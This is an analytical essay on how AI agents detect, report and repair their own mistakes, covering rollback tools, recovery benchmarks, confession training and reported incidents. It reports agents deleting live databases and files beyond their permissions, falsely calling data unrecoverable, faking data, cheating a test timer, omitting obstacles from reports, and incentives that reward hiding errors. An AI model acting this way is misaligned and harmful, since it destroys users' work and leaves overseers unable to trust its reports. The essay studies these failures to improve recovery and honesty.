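Few published systems offer any kind of rollback. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and found some form of rollback in 27 of them, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only restore an agent's memory, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment is rarer still. None of the 435 reported how often recovery worked after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues treat their counts as rough estimates, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback, so a less targeted search might have found an even smaller share.

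### A motive in the agent or a service outside it

Designers can try to give an agent its own motive to undo mistakes, or they can build an undo function into the software around it. Patil and colleagues favour the second approach because they doubt that training alone will make models correct all their errors. Their system, GoEx, runs a model's actions and lets the user reverse them after seeing the result. Where it can't reverse an action, it limits the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

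An outside rollback service doesn't depend on the agent noticing its mistake, which is useful because the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs usually ignored evidence of their mistakes. The service can also keep backups that the agent can't delete. In some real incidents, whether the owner recovered lost data depended on having such backups. Rolling back may not require intelligence, as the undo agent in STRATUS just goes through its stack in order.

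However, an outside service can get in the way of good work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. The check blocks anything that scores below 0.8. On simulated airline bookings, it raised the average task scores of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered the strongest model's from 0.66 to 0.54. Across three kinds of task and six models, it improved eight of 18 results. The task scores don't measure how much harm the check prevented, so the lost performance could sometimes be worth it. But customers often want irreversible things, and a check based only on reversibility can't detect when they do.

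Zhuang and colleagues found a similar drawback when a separate model blocked actions it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. For this model, letting the agent act and then roll back its mistakes worked far better than trying to prevent them, at least in a workspace where the software could restore every file that mattered.

The argument for giving the agent itself a motive to repair its mistakes is that undoing them often requires judgement. A service can restore a file, but it can't determine which of the agent's changes the user wanted, or what to tell 400 employees who have seen one another's salaries. People may also prefer one remedy to another when both would work. In Wang and colleagues' study, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would also have needed to change its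 plan or policy, because it would otherwise have followed the same faulty one again after the restoration.

Yu and colleagues' system combines the two approaches, since the agent can ask to go back but the reviewer decides. On the science tasks, the system succeeded in 73.4% of cases when only the agent could trigger a review, 72.3% when only the adjustable schedule could, and 76.8% when both could. But combining the agent's requests with a fixed schedule lowered success to 69.0%, so adding a second trigger doesn't always help. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it may have missed some of the same mistakes.

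## Choosing a remedy that people would want

Even an agent with good tools for undoing its actions has to decide which remedy to use. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose a remedy and whether agents can learn to choose the same way. They call the problem harm recovery, which means getting a computer from a harmful state to a safe one in a way people would approve of.

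In their main example, an agent installs a routine update from a software company's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate, so it looks genuine. The update adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that attackers use to flood other systems with traffic. Li and colleagues list four possible responses, each with drawbacks.

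| Remedy | Likely drawback |
|---|---|
| Cut the network connection and stop the malicious program | The program is still on the disk |
| Remove the update and anything it added, then run a virus scan | The scan may miss something |
| Restore the whole computer from a trusted backup | The owner loses any work done since the backup |
| Wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all passwords and check the other computers on the network | It takes longest and disrupts the most people |

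The agent had no good reason to doubt the update, so this is another party's fault and not a genuine error. Like the automated lorry that hits a child, the agent should still help contain the damage, but it shouldn't start refusing every update.

### Scoring the whole recovery

Li and colleagues describe a recovery as a path, made up of the harmful starting state, the agent's actions and the states that follow. The agent should use the policy that maximises

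the expected value of R(path), subject to the last state being safe.

R scores how good people would consider the recovery. Because it covers the whole path, two recoveries that end with the same clean computer can score differently, for instance if one took the office network down for a day. A state counts as safe once the agent has dealt with the harm as far as possible, so a leak can end in a safe state even though some people have read the file.

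The formula relies on a separate classifier to label each state as harmful or safe, so Li and colleagues treat harm detection as already solved. It also doesn't distinguish harm that the agent caused from harm that it merely found. The classifier's labels also affect when the agent stops. If the classifier labels the computer safe as soon as the botnet traffic ends, the agent can stop while the malicious program is still on the disk.

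### What people look for in a recovery

To find out what R should measure, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 invent situations in which an agent had caused harm, along with several recovery plans for each. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain what they liked and disliked. The researchers identified eight recurring qualities in the 40 responses.

A larger group then rated plans for these qualities from 1 to 5 and chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them. This produced 1,130 paired judgments. Li and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each quality affected the odds that people chose a plan, with the other seven held constant. The last column converts their coefficients into percentages.

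| Quality | What a high rating means | Change in odds per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent can carry out the plan quickly | +29% |
| Focus | The plan targets the main problem without overreach | +28% |
| Side harms | The plan avoids causing new harm | +9% |
| Communication | The agent keeps affected people well informed | +9% |
| Autonomy | The agent respects users' choices and consults them | +6% |
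| Likelihood of success | The plan will probably work | −2% |
| Long-term resolution | The harm is unlikely to happen again | −8% |
| Comprehensiveness | The plan deals with every part of the harm | −27% |

Only speed, focus and comprehensiveness had statistically significant effects. If two plans are otherwise equal but one scores a point higher for speed and focus and a point lower for comprehensiveness, the model predicts that people will choose that plan about 70% of the time.

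These results don't show that people are indifferent to the other qualities. People presumably care whether a plan works, so the missing effect may well mean that raters found success hard to judge from a written plan. The experiment also made speed and thoroughness compete more than they have to, because GPT-4.1 had instructions to make each plan an alternative to the earlier ones, not an addition to them. After the malicious update, an agent could combine the two by cutting the connection immediately and then asking the owner whether to wipe the disk.

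The weak effect of side harms matters because recoveries often cause new damage. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its intended changes. They estimate that the agent's next steps left new harm in 24.6% of confirmed cases (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. Others deleted the user's data or ordered the wrong product. Most cases involved a simulated shopping application and older models, so the rate may not apply to current agents. But a system that learns only from people's choices between written plans could give this risk too little weight.

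### How the weights shift with context

Li and colleagues sorted the situations into ten topics and estimated how much each quality mattered in each. Communication and autonomy mattered more in mental health support and in systems that control who has access to what. Speed mattered most in routing city traffic. Communication mattered less on social media than elsewhere.

These differences are plausible, but the estimates look too precise. The 95% interval for the effect of cloud energy management on the weight of focus is 0.12 wide. The standard error for focus across all situations implies a wider interval, about 0.31, even though it is based on far more data than any single topic provides. The general finding that priorities depend on the situation is therefore more reliable than any particular weight.

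### Disagreement or noise

Two people independently judged about 150 of the pairs, and they often chose different plans. Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa was 0.15, where 1 means two raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If raters chose each of the two plans half the time, they agreed on 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With so few pairs, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.3.

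Li and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a real difference in values, and some of the written explanations support this. One person chose a plan because it stopped further damage immediately. Another, with millions of dollars at stake, rejected a plan that only stopped the damage and chose one that began to arrange restitution. However, the researchers had told GPT-4.1 to write situations with "no single clear best way" to repair the harm. People might agree much more about an ordinary mistake, such as a file posted in the wrong channel.

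The judgments may also be noisy. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that reflects people's beliefs from disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people rating a language model's answers may have no settled preference, or may form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Li and colleagues' raters had to imagine an unfamiliar incident and give 16 separate scores before choosing a plan, so some of their choices could easily have been arbitrary. In another rating task, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who went back and forth between two answers were more likely to disagree with other raters, which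 suggests indecision.

Kappa can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose one plan in each pair is better and each rater picks it 69% of the time. Two raters will agree on about 57.5% of pairs. They will agree just as often if 69% of people firmly prefer one plan and 31% firmly prefer the other. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat all their choices, while error-prone raters would repeat only about 57.5% of them. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

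In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If judgments about recovery plans are equally unstable, each person reports their settled preference about 80% of the time. After correction for that noise, two people's settled preferences would match on about 71% of pairs. People's disagreement about recovery plans would then come partly from inconsistent judgments and partly from different preferences.

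If most of the disagreement is noise, designers can collect more ratings and average them. If people really want different things, averaging may lead to a remedy that many of the people harmed would reject. In that case, the agent should stop any harm that is still spreading and ask the affected person what to do about the rest.

### BackBench and the choice among ten plans

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called BackBench to test recovery on a simulated Ubuntu desktop. Its 50 tasks cover five kinds of harm:

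- loss of access to a system or its resources
- financial loss
- lost, corrupted or manipulated data
- deliberate misuse of a system
- security threats, including exposed personal data

Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50. A step is a single action, such as clicking a button or entering a command. In one task, which closely resembles the salary case, an agent has posted a link to sensitive employee information in a public channel instead of the accounting team's private one. Li and colleagues show a recovery in which the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the relevant people what happened.

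The unaided agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts the recovery without writing plans first. In the other two versions, the same model first writes ten recovery plans. In the rubric version, GPT-4.1 compares the plans two at a time using the eight qualities, and the agent receives the plan with the most wins. In the reward-model version, a small language model trained on the human judgments scores all ten plans, and the agent receives the one with the highest score. The agent can depart from the plan if something unexpected happens.

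Thirty people then watched pairs of videos showing different versions at work on the same task and chose the better recovery. Li and colleagues converted the choices into ratings like those used in chess. The reward-model version scored 120 points above the unaided agent, and the rubric version scored 75 points above it. A lead of D points means that people prefer the higher-rated version with probability

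1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 67% for 120 points and 61% for 75. The advantage was largest with the 15-step limit, where an agent can't afford many wasted actions.

GPT-4.1 also compared the recoveries, using written summaries.

| Comparison | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model over unaided agent | 67% | 67% |
| Rubric over unaided agent | 61% | 75% |
| Reward model over rubric | 57% | 40% |

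Both kinds of judge ranked the unaided agent last, but they disagreed about which of the other two was better. GPT-4.1 had also selected the plans in the rubric version, so it may have favoured recoveries based on its own choices. The difference between the two versions was within the margin of error for both kinds of judge, so there is little evidence that learning from human choices works better than giving a model the list of qualities.

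Writing a plan before acting can help by itself, so the gain over the unaided agent might have nothing to do with human preferences. Li and colleagues don't report a version that followed a single plan or one picked at random from the ten. The ratings are also relative, so the preferred agent may still have failed to repair the damage. In one comparison, both agents asked people to disregard an earlier message without explaining what to do instead. The instructions required raters to choose the agent that finished first when the outcomes were identical, so the rater chose the one that finished at 13 seconds over the one that finished at 19.

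### Recovering without being told to

BackBench tests how well agents repair damage, but not whether they have a drive to do so. The researchers staged the damage, so no agent had to recognise a mistake of its own. They also told the agent to repair it, and the instructions for writing plans told the model that it had done something harmful. Every task contained real harm, so an agent prone to needless repairs would not have lost points. The instructions also ruled out emailing the people affected, which removed one of the most common ways to report a mistake.

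Later experiments removed some of this help. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) had agents continue tasks that another policy had taken off course. Agents with no special instruction rarely restored the earlier state. Explicitly setting them to restore it raised their success rate more than tenfold, which suggests that they already had much of the ability to do this but little tendency to. However, this setup also gave them a picture of the state to restore, so some of the improvement came from better information.

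In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents resume their own failed runs at various points after the decisive mistake. Without a hint, GPT 5.5 noticed that something was wrong in 38% of cases and completed the task in 22%. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed in 33% and completed the task in 24%. Across the models tested, telling an agent that it had made an error helped about a third as much as also telling it where the error was. No model recovered when it resumed 25 steps after the mistake, when the relevant screenshot was no longer among the 20 that the agent could see.

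Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on examples of agents finding and repairing errors without hints. This raised its recovery rate from 0.35% to about 10%, while further training on ordinary successful runs left the rate unchanged. The recovery training improved the model's performance on tasks that began without an error, so it apparently did not make the model abandon sound work. These results are better evidence than BackBench that developers can train a tendency to repair mistakes, although the model still failed to recover in most cases.

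*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models on 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, including customer service for telecom and banking. To recover completely, an agent had to correct the error, avoid damaging anything else and finish the task. In tasks with a user, it also had to tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol was the strongest model, though it did not run the tasks involving personal apps.

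| What the model was told | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models corrected the error | All models recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| An earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| What the action had changed and how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

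Some of these failures were unavoidable, since Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the errors could not be fixed and found no fix for another 57. But even when an error had a known fix and the model had a repair plan, the best model completed only 54% of the recoveries in the telecom tasks and a set of scripted tool-use requests, and the best in the personal apps completed 30%. In most runs, the model continued from another model's record, so it was trying to repair mistakes it had not made.

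Finishing the task did not reliably show that an agent had repaired its error. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, and some of those left a duplicate payment. Admitting the error was no more reliable as a sign of repair. With a repair plan, the small model gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of the telecom and banking runs but never corrected it. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer in 74% of these runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

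## Damage by deployed agents, and whether they report it

Agents in ordinary use have also destroyed data that people needed. Four cases between July 2025 and November 2026 drew wide coverage. Reporters relied mainly on posts by the people affected, which quote the agents, so the only source for some details is what the agent wrote when asked to explain itself. The cases can't show how often agents repair their mistakes, because news coverage leaves out agents that quietly restore a lost file.

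### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system.

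When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission. Tom's Hardware quotes it as writing that it had "violated explicit instructions, destroyed months of work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. But "months of work" may have been an exaggeration, because an interview quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* puts Lemkin's time with the agent at nine days.

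The agent also misjudged what could be recovered. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that covers database changes, so the agent could have found the answer in its maker's documentation. Vanlightly observes in *Remediation* that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice. If he had followed it, he could have lost the data permanently.

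The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that the agent had also faked data and made false statements. The false statement about the rollback may have been an attempt to deceive, or the agent may not have known what its platform could do. The published exchanges don't show which.

### PocketOS and the deletion meant as a fix

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 one of its coding agents, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a separate copy of a system for testing) when it found that its login credentials didn't match. It came across an access token, a kind of digital key, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. That request deleted the live database and all the backups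 stored with it, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

The request took nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane complained that a single call to Railway's interface could erase a volume (a unit of storage) without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Crane emphasized these problems more than the model's decision.

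When asked to explain, the agent produced what Crane called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes it: "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". If that is right, the agent did the damage while trying to repair something, and its remedy was far larger than the problem. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns readers to be sceptical of details that come from the chatbot. Crane's account and the outage establish that the deletion happened, but the reason for it comes only from the agent.

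None of these accounts describes the agent trying to recover the data. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup, and its staff began rebuilding newer records by hand. The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", yet the company had its data back two days later. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* attributes the recovery to disaster backups that Railway kept at another site.

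### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had destroyed most of a live project on a Windows computer. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

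The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files. According to the developer's analysis, 7,332 were in the old copy and 48,218 were in the live project.

The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program for tracking changes, keeps a project's history. The developer had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable, and no outlet reported that the developer had recovered the files.

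This agent reported its mistake without being asked. It told the developer by name to stop and read, and wrote "I broke something", which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline. But the script had already finished. It deleted more than 500 files a second, so even a prompt warning would have come too late to save much, and only a limit inside the script could have helped. If the agent had counted the mirror's 7,332 files beforehand and set the script to halt after that many deletions, 40,886 of the live project's files would have survived even if every deletion had hit that project. The agent would have had to count without following the junctions, or it would have reached the same wrong total.

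The evidence is weaker here than in the other cases. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* traces the story to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. Users can also blame an agent wrongly. Another developer who accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes later found that their own testing tool was the cause.

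### A professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, he found a message from Claude, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) gives in Polish. Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn syllabus and a set of course notes from 2023, and that they could not be restored. It added that it had found one faulty citation while checking the pages but had not edited the notes.

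Claude noticed the deletion, admitted it without prompting and named the missing files, but it wrongly wrote as though nobody could restore them. Baude restored everything from earlier versions saved by Dropbox, where he kept the files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that Claude could not access this version history, so it may have been right that it could not restore the files itself.

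It is still unclear why Claude deleted the files. According to Cross, neither the model nor how it gained access to them is public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a fault in the file-handling tools or overly broad permissions. In the apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude accepts blame but doesn't identify what went wrong: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness".

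### Fluent apologies and missing repairs

| Case | How the admission came about | What the agent wrote about recovery | What restored the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Its user questioned it | A rollback was impossible | Replit's rollback |
| PocketOS | Its user asked for an explanation | Deleting a volume was irreversible | Railway's off-site backups |
| 48,218 files | Unprompted, after the script had finished | Nothing reported | No recovery reported |
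| Baude's notes | Unprompted, in a message | The files could not be restored | Dropbox's version history |

The agent did not restore anything in any of the four accounts. Where the data was recovered, a service outside the agent restored it, after the agent had described the loss as permanent. The agents appear to have judged whether recovery was possible by what they themselves could reach, although the Replit agent was wrong even about its own platform. It would have been more useful for Claude to tell Baude that it had no way to restore the files, and that he should check Dropbox's history before doing anything else. Such advice can be urgent because storage services often keep deleted versions for only a limited time.

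An agent's apology can come with useful help. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described how Google's coding agent Antigravity had wiped the personal folders on their hard drive. The agent wrote of its "infinite shame, regret, and guilt" and called its error unforgivable. It then told the user to turn the computer off at once, because Windows keeps writing temporary files that could overwrite the deleted ones. This advice limited further damage and gave recovery software a better chance, and it would have been just as useful without the expressions of guilt.

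Plain disclosure can also help people repair the damage. Futurism reports that the developer Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and that it deleted nearly two decades of family photographs. Claude told him which command its script had run, which folder it had assumed was empty, and what it had actually deleted. Someone trying to recover the photographs would need these facts.

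A repair can also cause the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that made an error during a backup and tried to undo it by deleting the user's home directory, which it took for a temporary copy. It apologized with only "Sorry, typo", whereas Antigravity apologized at length, so the length of an apology doesn't seem to show how well an agent handled its mistake.

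The agents' wording doesn't show what went on inside them either. Tom's Hardware reports that the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated its own conduct 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. Lemkin had asked for a reason and a score, so these answers are no evidence of anything like panic. Statements that a log can confirm, such as which command ran, when, and on which folder, are more useful to an investigator.

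### Why penalties can teach concealment

All four agents admitted the deletion, and two did so before anyone asked. Training could easily push agents to hide their mistakes instead, because a developer can penalise only the mistakes it discovers.

Suppose an agent loses F points whenever its developer learns of a mistake. If it admits the mistake, it loses F for certain. If it says nothing, the developer finds out with probability q and may then add a further penalty H for hiding it. Hiding costs less on average whenever

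q(F + H) < F.

With F = 10, q = 0.2 and no extra penalty, an admission loses the agent 10 points and silence loses it 2 on average. Training that lowers the agent's average loss will therefore favour silence. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because runs in which the agent happens to leave out a mistake score better on average, and training makes such runs more common.

Raising H would make admitting a mistake the better choice for the agent only if H exceeded 40 here, or 190 if the agent got better at hiding its mistakes and q fell to 0.05. A heavy penalty would also fall on agents that never noticed their mistakes, since an overlooked error looks the same from outside as a hidden one. An agent could protect itself by attaching a vague admission to everything it does, and its principals would soon stop reading these admissions.

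The developer could instead reduce the penalty for mistakes that the agent admits. With q = 0.2 and no extra penalty for hiding, that penalty would have to be less than 2 points. But then the agent would have little reason to avoid mistakes, as long as it admitted them. The developer can't easily use a single score to reward both careful work and honesty about careless work.

### Paying for honesty separately

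OpenAI researchers proposed splitting that score in two. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (December 2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, describe training GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model of that year, as follows:

1. The model completes its task, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.
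3. A second grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

Admitting a mistake therefore can't reduce the points the model earned for its answer. Confessing earns more on average than denying whenever the second grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. If the grader accepts 90% of true admissions and 60% of false denials, the model does better by confessing, even though most denials would succeed. Under the single penalty above, by contrast, a developer who caught 40% of hidden mistakes would still be teaching the agent to hide them.

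The training also gives the model no incentive to make mistakes in order to confess them. An honest report that nothing went wrong can earn as much as an honest admission, and the reward for the confession doesn't count towards the reward for the answer. SCoRe, the method for training self-correction, protects first answers in a similar way.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations unlike those in its training, including some that could lead it to invent facts, ignore instructions, cheat its grader or scheme. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. In one test, it had to write code that solved a mathematics problem impossibly fast. It cheated by setting the timer to zero, then said so in its confession.

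OpenAI reported that, averaged over its tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it concealed or overlooked about 9% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, 44%. Training improved honesty only modestly, which suggests that much of the gain came from asking the model to confess.

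The method has limits, some of which Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge. A model can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. A confession also reveals a problem without preventing it, and because the two rewards are separate, a model that cheats successfully keeps its reward for the answer even after admitting it cheated. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has trained its LLM to confess to bad behavior* (2025), Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, objected that nobody can fully trust a model's account of its own behaviour. A developer still has to check a confession against a log.

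Another weakness is that developers who collect confessions will be tempted to train their next model against the faults those confessions reveal. If an admission in one round lowers the reward for similar answers in the next, training again penalizes honesty. Developers therefore have to keep the two rewards separate in every round, which can be hard when the confessions expose something embarrassing.

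*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) tested a related idea, reporting during the task. Researchers trained agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to call a reporting tool whenever they behaved deceptively, and the agents then caused less undetected harm in unfamiliar settings. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to carry out much of the deception. An agent can more easily report deception it knows about than an accident such as its script going through a junction.

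Confession training would probably have changed little in the Replit and PocketOS cases, since both agents admitted what they had done when asked. It might have helped with the Replit agent's claims about recovery if the request for a confession had made the agent list what it had not checked. But a model can honestly report that a database is gone and still be wrong. Confessions also come only on request, while an owner who is away needs the agent to alert them unprompted. Of the models Dokme and colleagues tested without a repair plan, only GPT-6.1-sol usually did this.

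### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Agents can also mislead their principals by failing to report problems they did not cause. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

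An agent can make a mistake by not reporting a problem that wasn't its mistake, such as a missing file. Suppose an accountant asks for a year's total spending and the file for March is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven months and presents the sum as the annual total, it has made a mistake that the accountant can't see. If it says that March is missing, the same sum is a useful partial result.

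The omissions may come from how reports are scored in training. A grader who doesn't know that a file was missing may prefer a report that looks complete to one that admits a gap, and training on such scores would favour the omission. The models could evidently report more than they did, because OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Anyone who runs the same models in another tool has to know about the problem and supply similar instructions.

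## What the cases have in common, and how to test a corrective drive

Human guilt, side-effect penalties and rollback tools all produce some response to a bad state. They differ in what triggers the response, what ends it, and how they assign fault.

| Case | Trigger | How it assigns fault | Remedy | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human regret and guilt | A better result from a rejected option, or harm to someone | A sense of responsibility, which can be mistaken | A different choice next time, or amends | Repair of the damage, or relief from another source |
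| Artificial guilt | A loss, criticism or a forbidden act | A rule fixed in advance | Mostly restraint in later choices | Time, or nothing at all |
| Side-effect penalties | A difference from the baseline | A comparison with doing nothing | Undoing the change, under some baselines | A return to the baseline |
| Apologising robot | An upset user | A known bad state that has just arisen | An apology and new priorities | A limit of one apology per episode |
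| Self-correcting language models | A request to review an answer | None, since the answer is the model's own | A new answer | A set number of revisions |
| Rollback tools | A failed test, a worse measurement or a scheduled review | Usually the timing of the agent's actions | A return to an earlier state | A passed test or a recovered measurement |
| BackBench | An instruction to repair harm | The instruction, which blames the agent | A recovery plan | The agent's decision to finish, or the step limit |
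| Deployed agents | The owner's question, or the agent's own check | The agent's reading of its own record | An admission without a repair | The end of the message |

Most of these designs assume that the first step of a repair, detecting the error, is already done. BackBench tells the agent that it has done harm, so it tests only the later steps. AgentRewind relies on a test program that rejects bad work. The household robot can read its user's mood perfectly and has a list of bad states that might explain that mood. Self-correcting language models do have to find their own errors, but only after someone tells them to look.

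Side-effect penalties and STRATUS, the system that repairs cloud services, come closer to detecting harm by themselves. But both miss any harm their measures leave out, and neither can distinguish a mistake from a deliberate change that scores badly. Two of the deployed agents noticed their deletions without prompting, but neither restored the files.

Detection matters because errors start early. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. They estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of these errors. They based this estimate on the records and did not rerun the agents with such a judge.

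### Crossing error with blame

A useful test has to distinguish an agent that responds to its errors from one that responds to complaints. To do this, the tester can vary independently whether the agent made a mistake and whether anyone blames it. For the salary spreadsheet, the right responses are as follows.

| | Someone blames the agent | Nobody blames the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It posted the file to all staff | Check the log, remove the file, tell the manager who could see it, then stop | Notice the mistake, then do the same |
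| It posted the file to the finance team | Check the log, show that the file went to the right channel, and change nothing | Carry on with other work |

An agent that repairs something whenever anyone complains gets two of the four cells right, as does one that always makes a repair and one that never does. Only an agent that responds to its actual errors gets all four right. Many tests use only the top left cell, where the agent has erred and someone has told it so. An agent that merely gives in to complaints looks perfect on these tests.

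Agents often change working code when someone reports a fault that no longer exists. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that programmers had already fixed. The agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases, even when the project's history showed the fix. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a similar test with four models, which changed correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. The rates may differ partly because Mehta counted any submitted change, while Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests and documentation.

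Instructions can reduce these needless repairs. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and leave the code alone if they found nothing to fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly made no change in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling the agents only to reproduce the bug didn't help, so they apparently also had to be told that making no change could count as success.

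The same instruction made agents miss real faults. In 150 other tasks where an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone 81.3% of the time, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini 93.6%, up from 77.3%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in data analysis tasks where an agent must decide whether the earlier stages justify continuing. Permission to stop raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its share of correct decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. In both studies, the gain was larger than the loss, so the instruction did more than make agents passive. A tester who had measured only the cases where inaction was correct would still have missed the loss.

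### Other people's faults and bad luck

The tester should add cases where harm has occurred but the agent isn't to blame, such as the one where an administrator opens the finance channel to all staff. The agent passes if it reports the exposure without saying the mistake was its own.

In these cases, the tester must know for certain what caused the failure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, built some by splitting a task between a program that retrieves documents and an agent that answers a question from them. They count a failure as external if the necessary document is missing, and as the agent's fault if the document is there but the answer is still wrong. Their rule should also count it as the agent's fault if the document is missing and the agent invents an answer, because a missing document only excuses an agent for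 having no answer.

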